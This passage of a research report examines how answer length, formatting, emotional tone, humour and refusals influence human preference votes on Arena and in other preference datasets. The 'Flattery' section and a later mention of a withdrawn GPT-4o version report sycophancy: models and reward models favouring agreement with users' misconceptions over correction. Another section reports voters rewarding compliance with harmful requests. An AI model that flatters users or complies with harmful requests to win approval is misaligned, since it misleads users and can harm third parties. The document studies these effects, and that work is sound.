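Style control adds four features to the leaderboard's Bradley–Terry regression: the length of each answer in tokens, and its number of headers, bold phrases and lists. For each feature, the analyst calculates

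(count in answer A − count in answer B) / (count in A + count in B)

and rescales the result by its standard deviation. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 scores 0.33 before rescaling, whereas 520 against 500 scores only 0.02. The formula also has an odd consequence for formatting, since one bold phrase against none scores the same as fifty against none.

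The regression then estimates model scores and style coefficients together:

log-odds that A wins = (score of A − score of B) + Σ (style coefficient × style difference)

A model's adjusted score predicts how it would do against a rival whose answers had the same length and formatting. The 2024 coefficients, in logits per standard deviation, were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. An answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival should therefore win 56% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of about 43 points on the leaderboard. An increase of one standard deviation in lists is equivalent to about 5 points.

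When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, from 0.031 to 0.111, because of omitted-variable bias. Long answers tend to contain lists, so the list coefficient absorbed part of the effect of length. An analysis that measured cheerfulness but not length could inflate the apparent value of a cheerful tone by as much.

Adjusting for style moved some well-known models a long way in August 2024:

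| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (May version) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

A version of GPT-4o tuned for ChatGPT stayed in first place. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

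These changes fit what the organisers suspected, which is a reason for some caution. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French voting site Compar:IA, gives the same warning about its own leaderboard, where style control also changes several prominent positions. A more plausible ranking is weak evidence that an adjustment works, because people judge plausibility by other evaluations and their prior beliefs. Comparing the adjusted scores with tests that don't rely on votes is a better check, although such tests partly measure different abilities.

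Style control remains the default for text in 2026, but Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena switched the search leaderboard back to plain Bradley–Terry by default in August 2025, after noticing that style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 it added two terms to the regression for a new source of votes, ordinary chats that the site converts into comparisons. One term corrects for an advantage of the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage of models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

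Voters' preference for longer answers seems fairly stable. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the style coefficients stayed roughly the same over time in votes through July 2025. *RSI Arena* estimated the length coefficient at 0.17 and 0.39 in two stages of its own voting. These estimates are imprecise, and both 95% intervals include LMArena's 2024 value.

An analyst can add any measurable trait to Arena's method, and the organisers have tried a version that includes sentiment, but the resulting coefficient is harder to interpret. Scale AI, whose leaderboard controls for loading time as well as style, found that answers that took longer to load won more often, even with length and formatting held equal. Few people enjoy waiting, and Scale AI suggests that users take the delay as a sign of careful thought, but it also allows that some unmeasured trait of slow answers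 could be responsible. A positive coefficient for warmth could likewise reflect some unmeasured trait of warm answers.

### Flattery

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or good advice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of it in about 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They had a language model label the answers for various traits, including truthfulness, then used a regression to estimate how well each trait predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors that raters would prefer an answer.

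The team also tested whether sycophantic answers beat truthful ones. They wrote prompts in which a user asserts one of 266 misconceptions, with three kinds of answer: a persuasive endorsement of the misconception, a bare correction, and a correction that explained why the user was wrong. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

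The 95% figure overstates the effect of flattery, because a bare correction is also shorter and less informative than a persuasive essay. Explained corrections make for a fairer comparison. The effect of difficulty also fits the previous section's account, in which checking answers takes effort.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants split about evenly between them. In one, participants imagined being the narrator of a dispute in which other people had judged the narrator to be wrong, and read an answer that either took the narrator's side or did not. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not.

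Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. After the live conversations, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were also about 25% more convinced that they were right in the dispute and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

The effect could be stronger or weaker in preference labels than in these ratings. Each participant saw one kind of answer, whereas a rater sees two side by side and may notice the flattery more easily when the other answer disagrees. The participants also had a personal stake in being right. A paid annotator reading a stranger's question has less reason to enjoy a compliment, but an ordinary user or Arena visitor who asks about their own life is in much the same position as Cheng's participants.

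The most useful result on emotion comes from Cheng and colleagues, who made the delivery of advice more neutral without changing its content and found no difference in its effects. The effects came from what the answer told people about their own conduct. The study tested interpersonal advice, where the verdict is itself emotionally loaded, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of tone on factual questions.

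### Why these traits travel together

Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice left on the counter overnight is safe to eat. A plain answer might read: "No. Cooked rice left out overnight can contain a toxin that reheating does not destroy." A warmer one might read: "Great question, and well done for checking first! **Throw it away.** Cooked rice left out overnight can contain a toxin that reheating does not destroy."

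Both answers give the same facts, but the warm one is 25 words long and the other is 15. The warm answer also has bold text, an exclamation mark and a compliment. Arena's formula, applied to words instead of tokens, gives a length difference of 0.25, the same as for answers of 500 and 300 words. Style control would attribute part of any effect of warmth to length and part to the bold text.

This matters less in long answers. Adding ten warm words to a 300-word answer produces a length difference of only 0.016, so the regression is unlikely to attribute the effect of warmth to length. An analyst could check for the overlap by comparing the estimated effect of warmth in short and long answers. If controlling for length makes the effect vanish only in short answers, the control has probably removed some of the effect of warmth.

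The content of an answer can also link these traits. Agreement is usually welcome to the user, so a cheerful tone comes more naturally with it than with a correction. Training can link the traits too. A developer who tunes a model on popular answers may end up with one whose answers are long, heavily formatted, warm and agreeable. In every comparison with an older, plainer model, the answers will then differ in all four traits. The overly flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 was roughly this kind of model.

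### Three ways to separate them

Regression is the cheapest method because it uses existing votes. Its main weakness is that it can adjust only for traits that someone has measured. It also needs enough answers that are high in one trait but not in the other. If warmth and length have a correlation of 0.9, estimating the effect of warmth takes about five times as many votes as it would if the two traits were uncorrelated, for the same precision (1/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3).

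Regression can also remove real differences in quality. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes it both longer and better. The regression may then attribute some of the benefit of the reasoning to length. For this reason, LMSYS describes its analysis as observational and says it hopes to run randomised trials.

Matching avoids some of the assumptions in a regression formula by comparing only answers that are already alike, but such pairs are hard to find. If length, formatting, agreement and accuracy were independent and each divided into five equally common bands, two answers would fall into the same band on all four traits once in 625 pairs. That would leave about 200 of the 128,317 Arena votes that Fradkin and colleagues analysed. AdapAlpaca avoids this shortage by generating new references to match, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that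 shortening or lengthening an answer to a given length can change its meaning or quality.

Rewriting answers to change one trait at a time gives the best evidence of cause, because the experimenter decides which answer is warmer. But a language model told to make an answer warmer may also change other traits, for example by adding sentences or softening a correction. If it is forbidden to add words, the warmth takes space from the content. In the rice example, ten words of warmth in a 15-word answer would leave five for the advice. Experimenters can reduce these unintended changes by writing several versions, having separate readers score each one for every trait, and discarding those in which more than the intended trait has changed. The remaining versions may sound less natural than anything a model would normally write.

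Tone and agreement are the easiest pair to separate because a writer can vary them independently. If a user has read a partner's private messages and asks whether that was wrong, an answer can approve or disapprove, and do either warmly or coolly. Warm disapproval, such as "You were clearly hurting, but you shouldn't have read her messages," helps show which quality raters reward. If they reward warmth, they should prefer it to an equally long answer that says the same thing coolly. If they reward only agreement, they should prefer an answer that takes the user's side over either disapproving answer equally often.

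## Do voters favour answers with an emotional tone?

Cheerful answers usually beat neutral ones on Arena, but much of their lead disappears after adjusting for the model and the answer's length. Mildly negative answers tend to lose. This evidence comes from real choices between answers, so it bears directly on tone, but almost all of it is correlational.

### Arena's sentiment control

In April 2025 LMArena extended style control to tone. Its post, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, began from the impression that newer models wrote more expressively than older ones. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each conversation and assigned the chatbot's tone to one of five classes:

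- very positive: extremely enthusiastic, excited or cheerful
- positive: friendly, supportive or slightly cheerful
- neutral: calm, factual and straightforward
- negative: slightly dismissive, mildly critical or frustrated
- very negative: angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive

The instructions told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and whether the subject itself was pleasant, so a calm account of a disaster should count as neutral. LMArena then added the five classes and the number of emojis to its regression. It fitted one version with the usual style features and one without them:

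| Feature | Coefficient with length and formatting | Coefficient without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer length | 0.2381 | |
| Headers | 0.0290 | |
| Lists | 0.0201 | |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

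Each answer has exactly one tone, so only the differences between the tones' coefficients matter. The negative coefficient for neutral means that neutral answers did worse than positive ones, but not that a neutral tone itself loses votes. Without controls for length and formatting, the gap between very positive and neutral widened from 0.054 to 0.088, probably because very positive answers also tend to be longer and more heavily formatted. Emojis made almost no difference with or without these controls. LMArena gave no margins of error.

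When the ranking was adjusted for style, emojis and tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. Tone is only one possible reason, because the adjustment also covers length. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared the experimental Llama with the version that Meta released to the public, on the same prompts. In nearly every pair of responses, the experimental version's response was more enthusiastic, but it was also longer and used more bold and italic text.

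LMArena also calculated how often each tone beat each of the others, without adjusting for anything. Each figure is the percentage of contests that the tone on the left won:

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very negative | | 65 | 54 | 40 | 43 |
| Negative | 35 | | 36 | 29 | 22 |
| Neutral | 46 | 64 | | 41 | 36 |
| Positive | 60 | 71 | 59 | | 45 |
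| Very positive | 57 | 78 | 64 | 55 | |

### Why the win rates look large and the coefficients small

Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, a lead of 0.56 logits. The gap between the coefficients for the two tones is a tenth of that.

The discrepancy is partly due to units, because Arena's coefficients are in logits per standard deviation. LMArena doesn't specify how it coded tone. If it followed LMSYS's usual formula, the "very positive" feature is 1 when only answer A is very positive, −1 when only answer B is, and 0 otherwise.

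Suppose that 5% of answers are very positive and that the tones of paired answers are unrelated. The feature then differs from zero in 9.5% of pairs, and its standard deviation is √0.095, or about 0.31. Making an answer very positive moves the feature by 1, or 3.2 standard deviations, which adds about 0.09 logits. The answer also stops being neutral, which adds another 0.04 logits if 76% of answers are neutral. That share comes from Fradkin and colleagues, who classified Arena answers with a different model and found 22% positive and 2% negative.

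On these assumptions, a very positive answer should beat an otherwise equal neutral one 53% of the time. If only 1% of answers are very positive, the figure is 56%. Treating the printed coefficients as logits would give 51%.

The rest of the gap arises because the raw win rates compare answers from different models. Without length and formatting in the regression, the same calculation gives 55% if very positive answers make up 5% of the total and 59% if they make up 1%. The remaining difference from 64% must come mainly from the model scores, meaning that very positive answers came disproportionately from models that win often anyway. Model strength would account for about 60% of the 0.56 logits if the share is 5% and about a third if it is 1%.

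The regression could also miss some of the appeal of a cheerful tone. If a model is cheerful in every answer, the regression can't separate the effect of its tone from its other merits, so any benefit from the tone is included in the model's score. The tone coefficients are therefore estimated from models whose tone varies between answers. Voters might like a consistently warm chatbot for reasons that this variation doesn't capture.

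A 53% win rate still amounts to about 23 points on the leaderboard. That could move a model several places if its rivals are close, but only if its answers were always very positive and theirs were always neutral.

### Do voters reward negative emotion too?

LMArena concluded that voters tend to prefer emotional expression, positive or negative, to a dry or purely factual tone, but its table supports this only for positive emotion. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers beat negative ones just as often. If 2% of answers are negative, the regression coefficients also imply that a negative answer beats an otherwise equal neutral one only 46% of the time.

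The evidence that voters favour negative emotion comes from the very negative answers, which beat neutral answers 54% of the time and negative answers 65% of the time. LMArena suggests that some users had asked for harsh answers with prompts such as "Roast me". The next section covers this possibility, along with humour and provocation.

The examples that LMArena published suggest another explanation. In the "very negative" example, the chatbot responded to a trick question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time by saying that this never happened, that it is impossible, and that the question is nonsense. The reply is blunt, but correct and hardly emotional. In the "negative" example, the chatbot criticised the wording of a puzzle about a girl whose three brothers each have two sisters, then concluded that she had seven sisters, when she has one.

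Voters could easily prefer the first kind of answer to a neutral one that accepts a false premise, and reject the second kind because it is wrong. LMArena didn't report whether these answers won, and they may not be typical. But they show that answers in different classes can differ in accuracy as well as emotional tone, and the regression has no term for accuracy.

### Preferred answers that sound less human

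Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that people prefer answers that sound less human. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" and after "It said". Their score, HUMT, is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. "Hello!" scores above zero, because the speaker is usually a person, and computer code scores below zero. The score uses only the first 300 characters of an answer, so an opening pleasantry affects it strongly.

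In all five datasets the team examined, preferred answers had lower average scores for human-likeness than rejected ones. The difference was largest in PRISM, where preferred answers were about 4% less human-like. That percentage compares average scores, so it doesn't show how often the more human-like answer lost. When a PRISM participant had simply said hello, preferred answers were instead 3% more human-like, but this difference was not statistically significant.

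Two of the datasets provide little evidence about how people choose between chatbot answers, because UltraFeedback uses scores from GPT-4 and Stanford Human Preferences uses Reddit comments. The other three are PRISM, HH-RLHF and early votes from Arena itself.

Comparing averages also doesn't control for differences in answer quality. In one pair from Cheng and colleagues, a user asked a chatbot how old it was. The rejected answer was "i am 30 years old", while the preferred one said it was an AI without a physical form. In another, a user asked how to make some code run asynchronously. The rejected answer began "No problem, I can help you with that!" and the preferred one began listing methods. Several of the rejected answers came from weak early models that chatted instead of answering. By 2025, some of the strongest models on Arena also wrote some of the most cheerful answers. Differences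 in model quality could therefore have made a personal tone look unpopular in the older data and popular in the newer data, even if voters' feelings about tone never changed.

### Cheerful, warm and human-like are different things

Both findings could also hold without any such distortion, because they concern different traits. *HUMT DUMT* includes several example answers to a question about the capital of Malawi. "Maybe it's Lilongwe?" sounds human without being cheerful. A travel brochure that calls Lilongwe a wonderful city full of delightful gardens is cheerful, but no particular person seems to be speaking. A message of condolence can be warm and human without being cheerful.

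Human-like tone correlated at 0.87 with a measure of social closeness but only at 0.45 with a measure of warmth, so warmth accounts for about a fifth of the variation in human-like tone. Human-like tone also includes habits, such as hedging, that voters dislike for reasons unrelated to warmth. "Maybe it's Lilongwe?" is less useful than a plain statement, and Findeis and colleagues found that the answer expressing more uncertainty won only 41% of the time on Arena.

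One conflict remains. Preferred answers in *HUMT DUMT* also scored lower on warmth, whereas Findeis and colleagues found that raters favour friendliness, including in PRISM, which both teams analysed. Findeis and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decide which of two answers showed more of a trait, then checked how often raters had chosen that answer. They report the result as Cohen's kappa, which here runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance. Adding one and dividing by two turns it into a win rate:

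| The answer that is more … | MultiPref | Arena, 2024 | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| enthusiastic | 73% | 59% | 56% |
| friendly | 71% | 53% | 62% |
| empathetic | 73% | 54% | 64% |
| emotional | 72% | 58% | 50% |
| polite | 71% | 51% | 63% |
| formal | 62% | 53% | 65% |
| casual | 60% | 60% | 35% |
| verbose | 68% | 58% | 64% |
| factually correct | 76% | 68% | 76% |

PRISM participants, many of whom discussed controversial subjects, liked friendly and polite answers but also formal ones, and they disliked casual language. This partly resolves the conflict. The warmth score in *HUMT DUMT* is based on whether a text is more likely to follow "The friend said" or "The mentor said" than "The stranger said" or "The examiner said". A courteous, formal answer can seem friendly to a reader and still sound more like an examiner than a friend.

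The enthusiastic answer won 59% of the time on Arena, the same rate LMArena found for positive answers against neutral ones, although the two teams used different classifiers and different votes. Neither figure adjusts for length or for which model wrote the answer. Longer answers also won more often in all three datasets. This effect was largest in MultiPref, where every measure of emotional tone also had its highest win rate, so some of the apparent preference for friendliness there may be due to length.

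These preferences can determine only some of the labels, because fewer than one pair in five had both an answer that seemed more enthusiastic and a winner chosen by the rater. In every dataset, the more factually correct answer won more often than the more enthusiastic or empathetic one. However, a language model also judged which answer was more correct, and it may have mistaken confident writing for accuracy. A later section covers how much tone matters when accuracy is equal.

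### Why more votes would not settle it

The two answers in an Arena contest come from different models, so they differ in what they claim and leave out as well as in tone. LMArena acknowledges that positive answers may simply be better.

Refusals can make voters appear to favour a positive tone even if they don't. In Findeis and colleagues' Arena sample, when only one of the two answers refused a request and the voter chose a winner, the refusal won about one time in eight. Such pairs made up 7% of the sample. A refusal is seldom cheerful, so a classifier will usually label it neutral or negative. If voters cared nothing about tone, but the neutral answer was a refusal in 7% of contests between positive and neutral answers, the positive answers would win 53% of those contests. This advantage is as large as the whole effect of a very positive tone under the first set of assumptions above.

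Better answers can also make a chatbot seem warmer. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, a 2026 experiment, varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately. Raising its warmth from minimal to maximal increased participants' ratings of how warm it seemed by 2.8 points, and raising its competence from minimal to medium increased them by 1.1 points. Competence affected whether the chatbot seemed to understand users' feelings nearly as much as warmth did. People who call a chatbot warm may partly be reporting that it was useful, so perceived warmth could correlate with votes even if tone had no effect on choices.

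### Experiments on warmth and empathy

The most relevant test of what people choose is a follow-up experiment in *HUMT DUMT*. Cheng and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 on 500 pairs of answers in which raters had preferred the less human-like one. They picked 500 new prompts on which the trained model sounded clearly less human than the original, and asked three people to choose between the two models' answers to each prompt. The majority preferred the trained model on 40% of prompts and the original on 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

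The raters' comments suggest that opposing tastes partly cancelled out. Some liked the original model for being "personable" and "engaging", while others found it "too friendly". One objected to an AI implying that it was sorry when it cannot feel anything. Individual raters could therefore have had strong preferences even though the average was near zero. Raters also praised the trained model for giving more information in fewer words, so the training had changed more than tone.

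Studies of emotional support show a clearer preference for empathy. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters judged replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Replies by three language models averaged 4.1 to 4.2 for empathy, compared with 3.7 for replies by people with a background in psychology. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen model reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one a little over 60% of the time. Raters also found the models' replies more appropriate. They liked these replies even though they were formulaic, which is what "templatic" in the title means.

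*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) uses data closer to a preference label because its raters chose between conversations. In a preregistered experiment covering 150 conversations in five scenarios, the ranking from those choices correlated at 0.85 with a language model's ranking of empathic skill. No single component of the empathy score predicted when people and the model would agree. Raters seem to have responded to skilful support as a whole, which includes saying suitable things and saying them kindly.

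In these settings people come for comfort, so empathy is part of what makes an answer good. The results can't be carried over to questions about tax or programming. Another reason for caution is that a more neutral delivery made no difference in the advice experiments in the previous section.

None of these experiments asked raters to choose between a warm and a neutral version of the same answer, though such pairs are easy to produce. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite chatbot answers in the voice of a close and supportive friend, then to remove the warmth while keeping the information. The researchers checked 100 of the rewritten answers by hand. They used the answers to train models, and a later section discusses the effects on accuracy, which *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*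 (2026) disputes.

*Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) measures how a request for one style changes others. It asks eight models for each of 13 styles, one at a time, and a judging model compares every styled answer with a neutral one on all 13. Two judging models agreed on 76% of individual pairs, but their overall win rates for the styles correlated at 0.98. Automatic labels like these can therefore be consistent about average tone while often disagreeing about a particular answer. An experimenter who wants to know whether a rewritten answer is warmer than the original, and no less accurate, would still need people to check it.

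## Do raters reward jokes and provocative content?

Raters favour jokes and informal language in some preference datasets and disfavour them in others. On Arena, voters usually prefer answers that comply with outrageous requests to refusals. This evidence is directly about humour and provocation, and most of it comes from real choices, but it is correlational, and none of it shows that raters prefer a joke to a correct answer.

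### Finding traits without naming them first

A classifier like those in the previous section can measure only the traits that researchers thought to name. Movva and colleagues designed *What's In My Human Feedback?* to discover traits from the answers themselves. They analysed seven datasets in four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's describes how the two differ.
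2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, compresses this difference into 32 numbers and then tries to reconstruct it from them. Training forces most of the 32 to zero, leaving about four active for a typical pair, so that each tends to capture one recognisable trait. A positive value means that answer A has more of the trait, and a negative value means that answer B does.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a trait and describes what sets the answers apart, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the team drops the trait if the two sets of values don't match well enough.
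4. A logistic regression estimates how the trait predicts raters' choices when length is held equal:

log-odds that A wins = α + β × trait + γ × difference in length

The team reports each effect as a change in win rate, which is an answer's chance of winning when it has more of the trait minus its chance when the other answer has more. Because the order of the answers is random, an effect of +10 points means the answer with more of the trait wins about 55% of the time.

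Movva and colleagues found that predicting raters' choices from a few simple traits gave 93% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing on Arena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF.

The method analyzes only the answers, so it treats a joke the same whether or not the user asked for one. The study also can't show that raters prefer jokes to accuracy, because the team removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. They did this because correctness might dominate raters' choices on those prompts, and embeddings are unlikely to capture it.

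### Jokes, slang and strong opinions

These are the traits closest to humour, emotion and provocation in four of the datasets:

| Dataset | The answer … | Change in win rate (points) | Probably significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 | yes |
| Reddit | makes a joke instead of giving detailed guidance | +3 | no |
| Reddit | offers a dismissive quip and no practical advice | −3 | no |
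| HH-RLHF | has a neutral tone without profanity | +14 | yes |
| HH-RLHF | avoids expressing emotions or moral judgements | −5 | yes |
| PRISM | is formal and avoids inflammatory or partisan language | +9 | yes |
| PRISM | asserts definite opinions | −8 | yes |
| PRISM | won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | yes |
| Arena | writes explicit content instead of refusing | +1 | no |
| Arena | avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | yes |
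| Arena | refuses the request | −31 | yes |

The last column is inferred from Movva and colleagues' totals. On Reddit, 12 of 25 traits had significant effects after a correction for the number of tests, and exactly 12 had effects of six points or more, so the joke's effect of +3 is very probably not significant. The same reasoning gives cut-offs of six points for Arena, seven for PRISM and four for HH-RLHF.

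Even a reliable +3 would be hard to interpret, because this trait compares making a joke with giving guidance. Readers might like jokes a lot and still want the missing advice. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a joke added to an otherwise complete answer.

A second test gives better evidence. Movva and colleagues chose 12 traits general enough to occur in several datasets, then used GPT-5 mini to judge which answer showed more of each trait in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. Flippant jokes in place of substantive advice raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena and lowered it on HH-RLHF. An informal, expressive tone, with jokes, exclamations and emojis, was very popular on Arena but unpopular in PRISM, where it had a larger effect than any other trait tested.

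The result for tone agrees with Findeis and colleagues' finding that casual answers did well on Arena and badly in PRISM. The result for jokes on Arena has less support because it depends on the second test alone. None of the 22 traits that the autoencoder found there refers to humour.

Language models acting as raters can favour playfulness too. In the Tulu 3 dataset, where a language model supplied most of the labels, an answer lost 12 points for a serious tone without humour.

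### Why jokes win in one place and lose in another

The four datasets differ in who made the choices and why:

| Dataset | Who chose | Who wrote the prompt | What the raters were there to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | Readers of a public forum | Another user | Read and vote as they pleased |
| Arena | Visitors to the site | The voter | Try out models on anything, including games and fiction |
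| HH-RLHF | Paid annotators | The annotator | Pick the more helpful answer, or try to provoke harmful answers and pick the more harmful one, which the dataset then counts as the loser |
| PRISM | Paid participants | The participant | Discuss values and controversial subjects |

Most people who vote on a Reddit thread don't need the answer to its question. Someone with a leaking sink wants instructions, but other readers may enjoy a joke more. Movva and colleagues counted a comment as preferred if it had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the comment it was compared with, so the label reflects what voters liked, whether or not it helped the person who asked.

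PRISM encouraged participants to talk about subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke can seem callous. Participants disliked answers that declined to take a position even more than answers that asserted a definite opinion. This suggests they wanted the model to engage with provocative subjects without being provocative.

These explanations are plausible, but the datasets differ in every column and also in the quality of their answers. HH-RLHF's answers came from much weaker models than most of Arena's, so their jokes may have been worse. To find out which difference matters, researchers would have to change one at a time, for example by showing the same pairs of answers to the person who asked the question and to bystanders.

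Comparing different prompts on a single site removes some of these differences. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) did this with Arena votes on Llama 3 70B, an older model that scored about as well on Arena as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although both beat it on standard tests of knowledge. GPT-4o read samples of the answers and proposed traits that distinguished Llama's from the others. Two language models then judged which answer in each pair showed more of each trait, and a regression related those judgements to the votes.

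Llama's answers were friendlier and funnier, commented less on ethics and engaged more readily with sensitive subjects. Across all prompts, voters tended to prefer humour and less commentary on ethics. Humour and expressive emotion were associated with winning in writing, humanities questions and general chat, but with losing in science, mathematics and coding, where logical rigour was the best predictor of a win.

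Unlike Arena's own regression, the analysis had no term for each model's overall quality. If Llama won on creative prompts because it followed instructions better, the analysis would attribute some of those wins to its humour. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that accurate answers may seem more engaging because they are clear. The traits they studied also predicted only 61% of votes correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, so votes depended mostly on other factors or chance.

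### Outrageous requests

The largest effect that Movva and colleagues found on Arena was a 31-point penalty for refusing, which implies that the refusing answer won about 34% of the time. Findeis and colleagues found that refusals won only about one time in eight, but the two figures are compatible. The autoencoder's refusal trait was active in 16% of pairs, whereas exactly one answer refused in 7% of the pairs that Findeis and colleagues examined. If clear refusals accounted for 7 of those 16 percentage points and won one time in eight, and the other answers with the trait won half the time, the average win rate would be 34%.

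In the comparisons where the refusal trait was strongest, one model had usually declined a sexual, harmful or otherwise toxic request that the other fulfilled, and voters overwhelmingly chose the model that complied. Some of these requests were more grotesque than dangerous. One user asked for an interview with a plane-crash survivor and hinted heavily that the survivor had eaten the other passengers. One model wrote the scene, including a remark about "juicy memories", and the other model's reply expressed discomfort with the request.

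In these votes, the user had asked for shocking content and only one response provided it. A voter who cares only about getting what they asked for would choose that response, so the votes don't show that shocking content is attractive in itself. The 21-point penalty for answers full of disclaimers and hypotheticals has a similar explanation, since caution can also leave a request only partly fulfilled.

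The preference for sexual content is slightly more informative. Answers that avoided it lost 14 points, and the effect did not change when Movva and colleagues excluded the 8.8% of pairs with an explicit refusal, so refusals can't explain all of it. But many of these users had presumably asked for a sexual story, so the tamer answer may still have followed the prompt less closely. Writing explicit content instead of refusing had an effect of only +1, which seems to contradict the large penalty for refusals and suggests that these automatic descriptions are rough.

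A fairer test of whether raters reward provocation would use ordinary prompts and two complete answers. If a user asks whether to learn Spanish or French, one answer could compare the languages politely and the other could make the same comparison while insulting the French. We can't tell from the Arena results which answer raters would prefer.

### When a user asks to be insulted

Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time in the tone analysis described in the previous section. Arena's *Sentiment Control* attributes this to prompts such as "Roast me" and "Make fun of me", where voters reward a chatbot that plays along. This explanation is reasonable but untested. A simple check would be to calculate the win rate with and without the prompts that ask for insults.

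If the explanation is right, the average combines two opposite preferences. Suppose, for illustration, that harsh answers win 80% of comparisons when the user has asked for a roast and 30% otherwise. Roast prompts would then have to make up 48% of the comparisons involving very negative answers to produce the overall figure of 54%. A developer who read the 54% as a general taste for harshness would underestimate how often raters prefer it on roast prompts and miss that they usually reject it elsewhere.

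Raters are right to prefer a good roast when the user asked for one, since a gentle list of the user's strengths would be a bad answer even if it were all true. These votes cause problems only if an analyst takes them as evidence that the model is more accurate, or if a reward model trained on them learns to prefer sarcasm in answers to medical questions.

Reward models normally take the prompt as input, so they can in principle learn to distinguish prompts that call for jokes or provocation from prompts that don't. Whether they do depends on how many examples of each kind the data contain. But a leaderboard adds wins on roasts and wins on medical questions into one score, so a model could gain from being funny on request without becoming any more useful for medical questions.

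The same defence doesn't cover every popular answer to an outrageous request. Someone who asks to be roasted is the target and can judge whether they enjoyed it. But a user who asks how to harass a former partner may be just as satisfied with the answer, and the harm falls on someone who doesn't get to rate it. The label accurately records what the user wanted in both cases, but a developer has reason to train on it only in the first. A later section covers attempts to relabel harmful Arena votes.

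### How far people agree about what is funny

Raters who all want a joke may still disagree about which joke is funnier. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025), five expert annotators chose the funnier of two captions for a cartoon. Two annotators choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. They actually agreed 77% of the time when the captions ranked 10th and 1,000th, and 68% when the captions ranked 30th and 300th.

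Raters may agree less when both jokes are decent. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) asked three people to compare 90 pairs of machine-written jokes, chosen because both jokes were funny. They report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.416, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance means a coin toss between the two jokes, two people agreed about 71% of the time. But Ajayi and Mitra recorded each choice as the name of the winning model. If they calculated chance over all nine model names, the same alpha would mean that people agreed only about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

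Ratings of single texts show even less agreement. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) lists alphas for 10,000 texts, each rated by 20 people, who agreed less on whether a text was funny (0.12) than on whether it was offensive (0.52).

An alpha of 0.12 doesn't mean that funniness is pure noise. A standard formula for the reliability of an average is

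reliability of the average of *k* ratings = *k*α / (1 + (*k* − 1)α)

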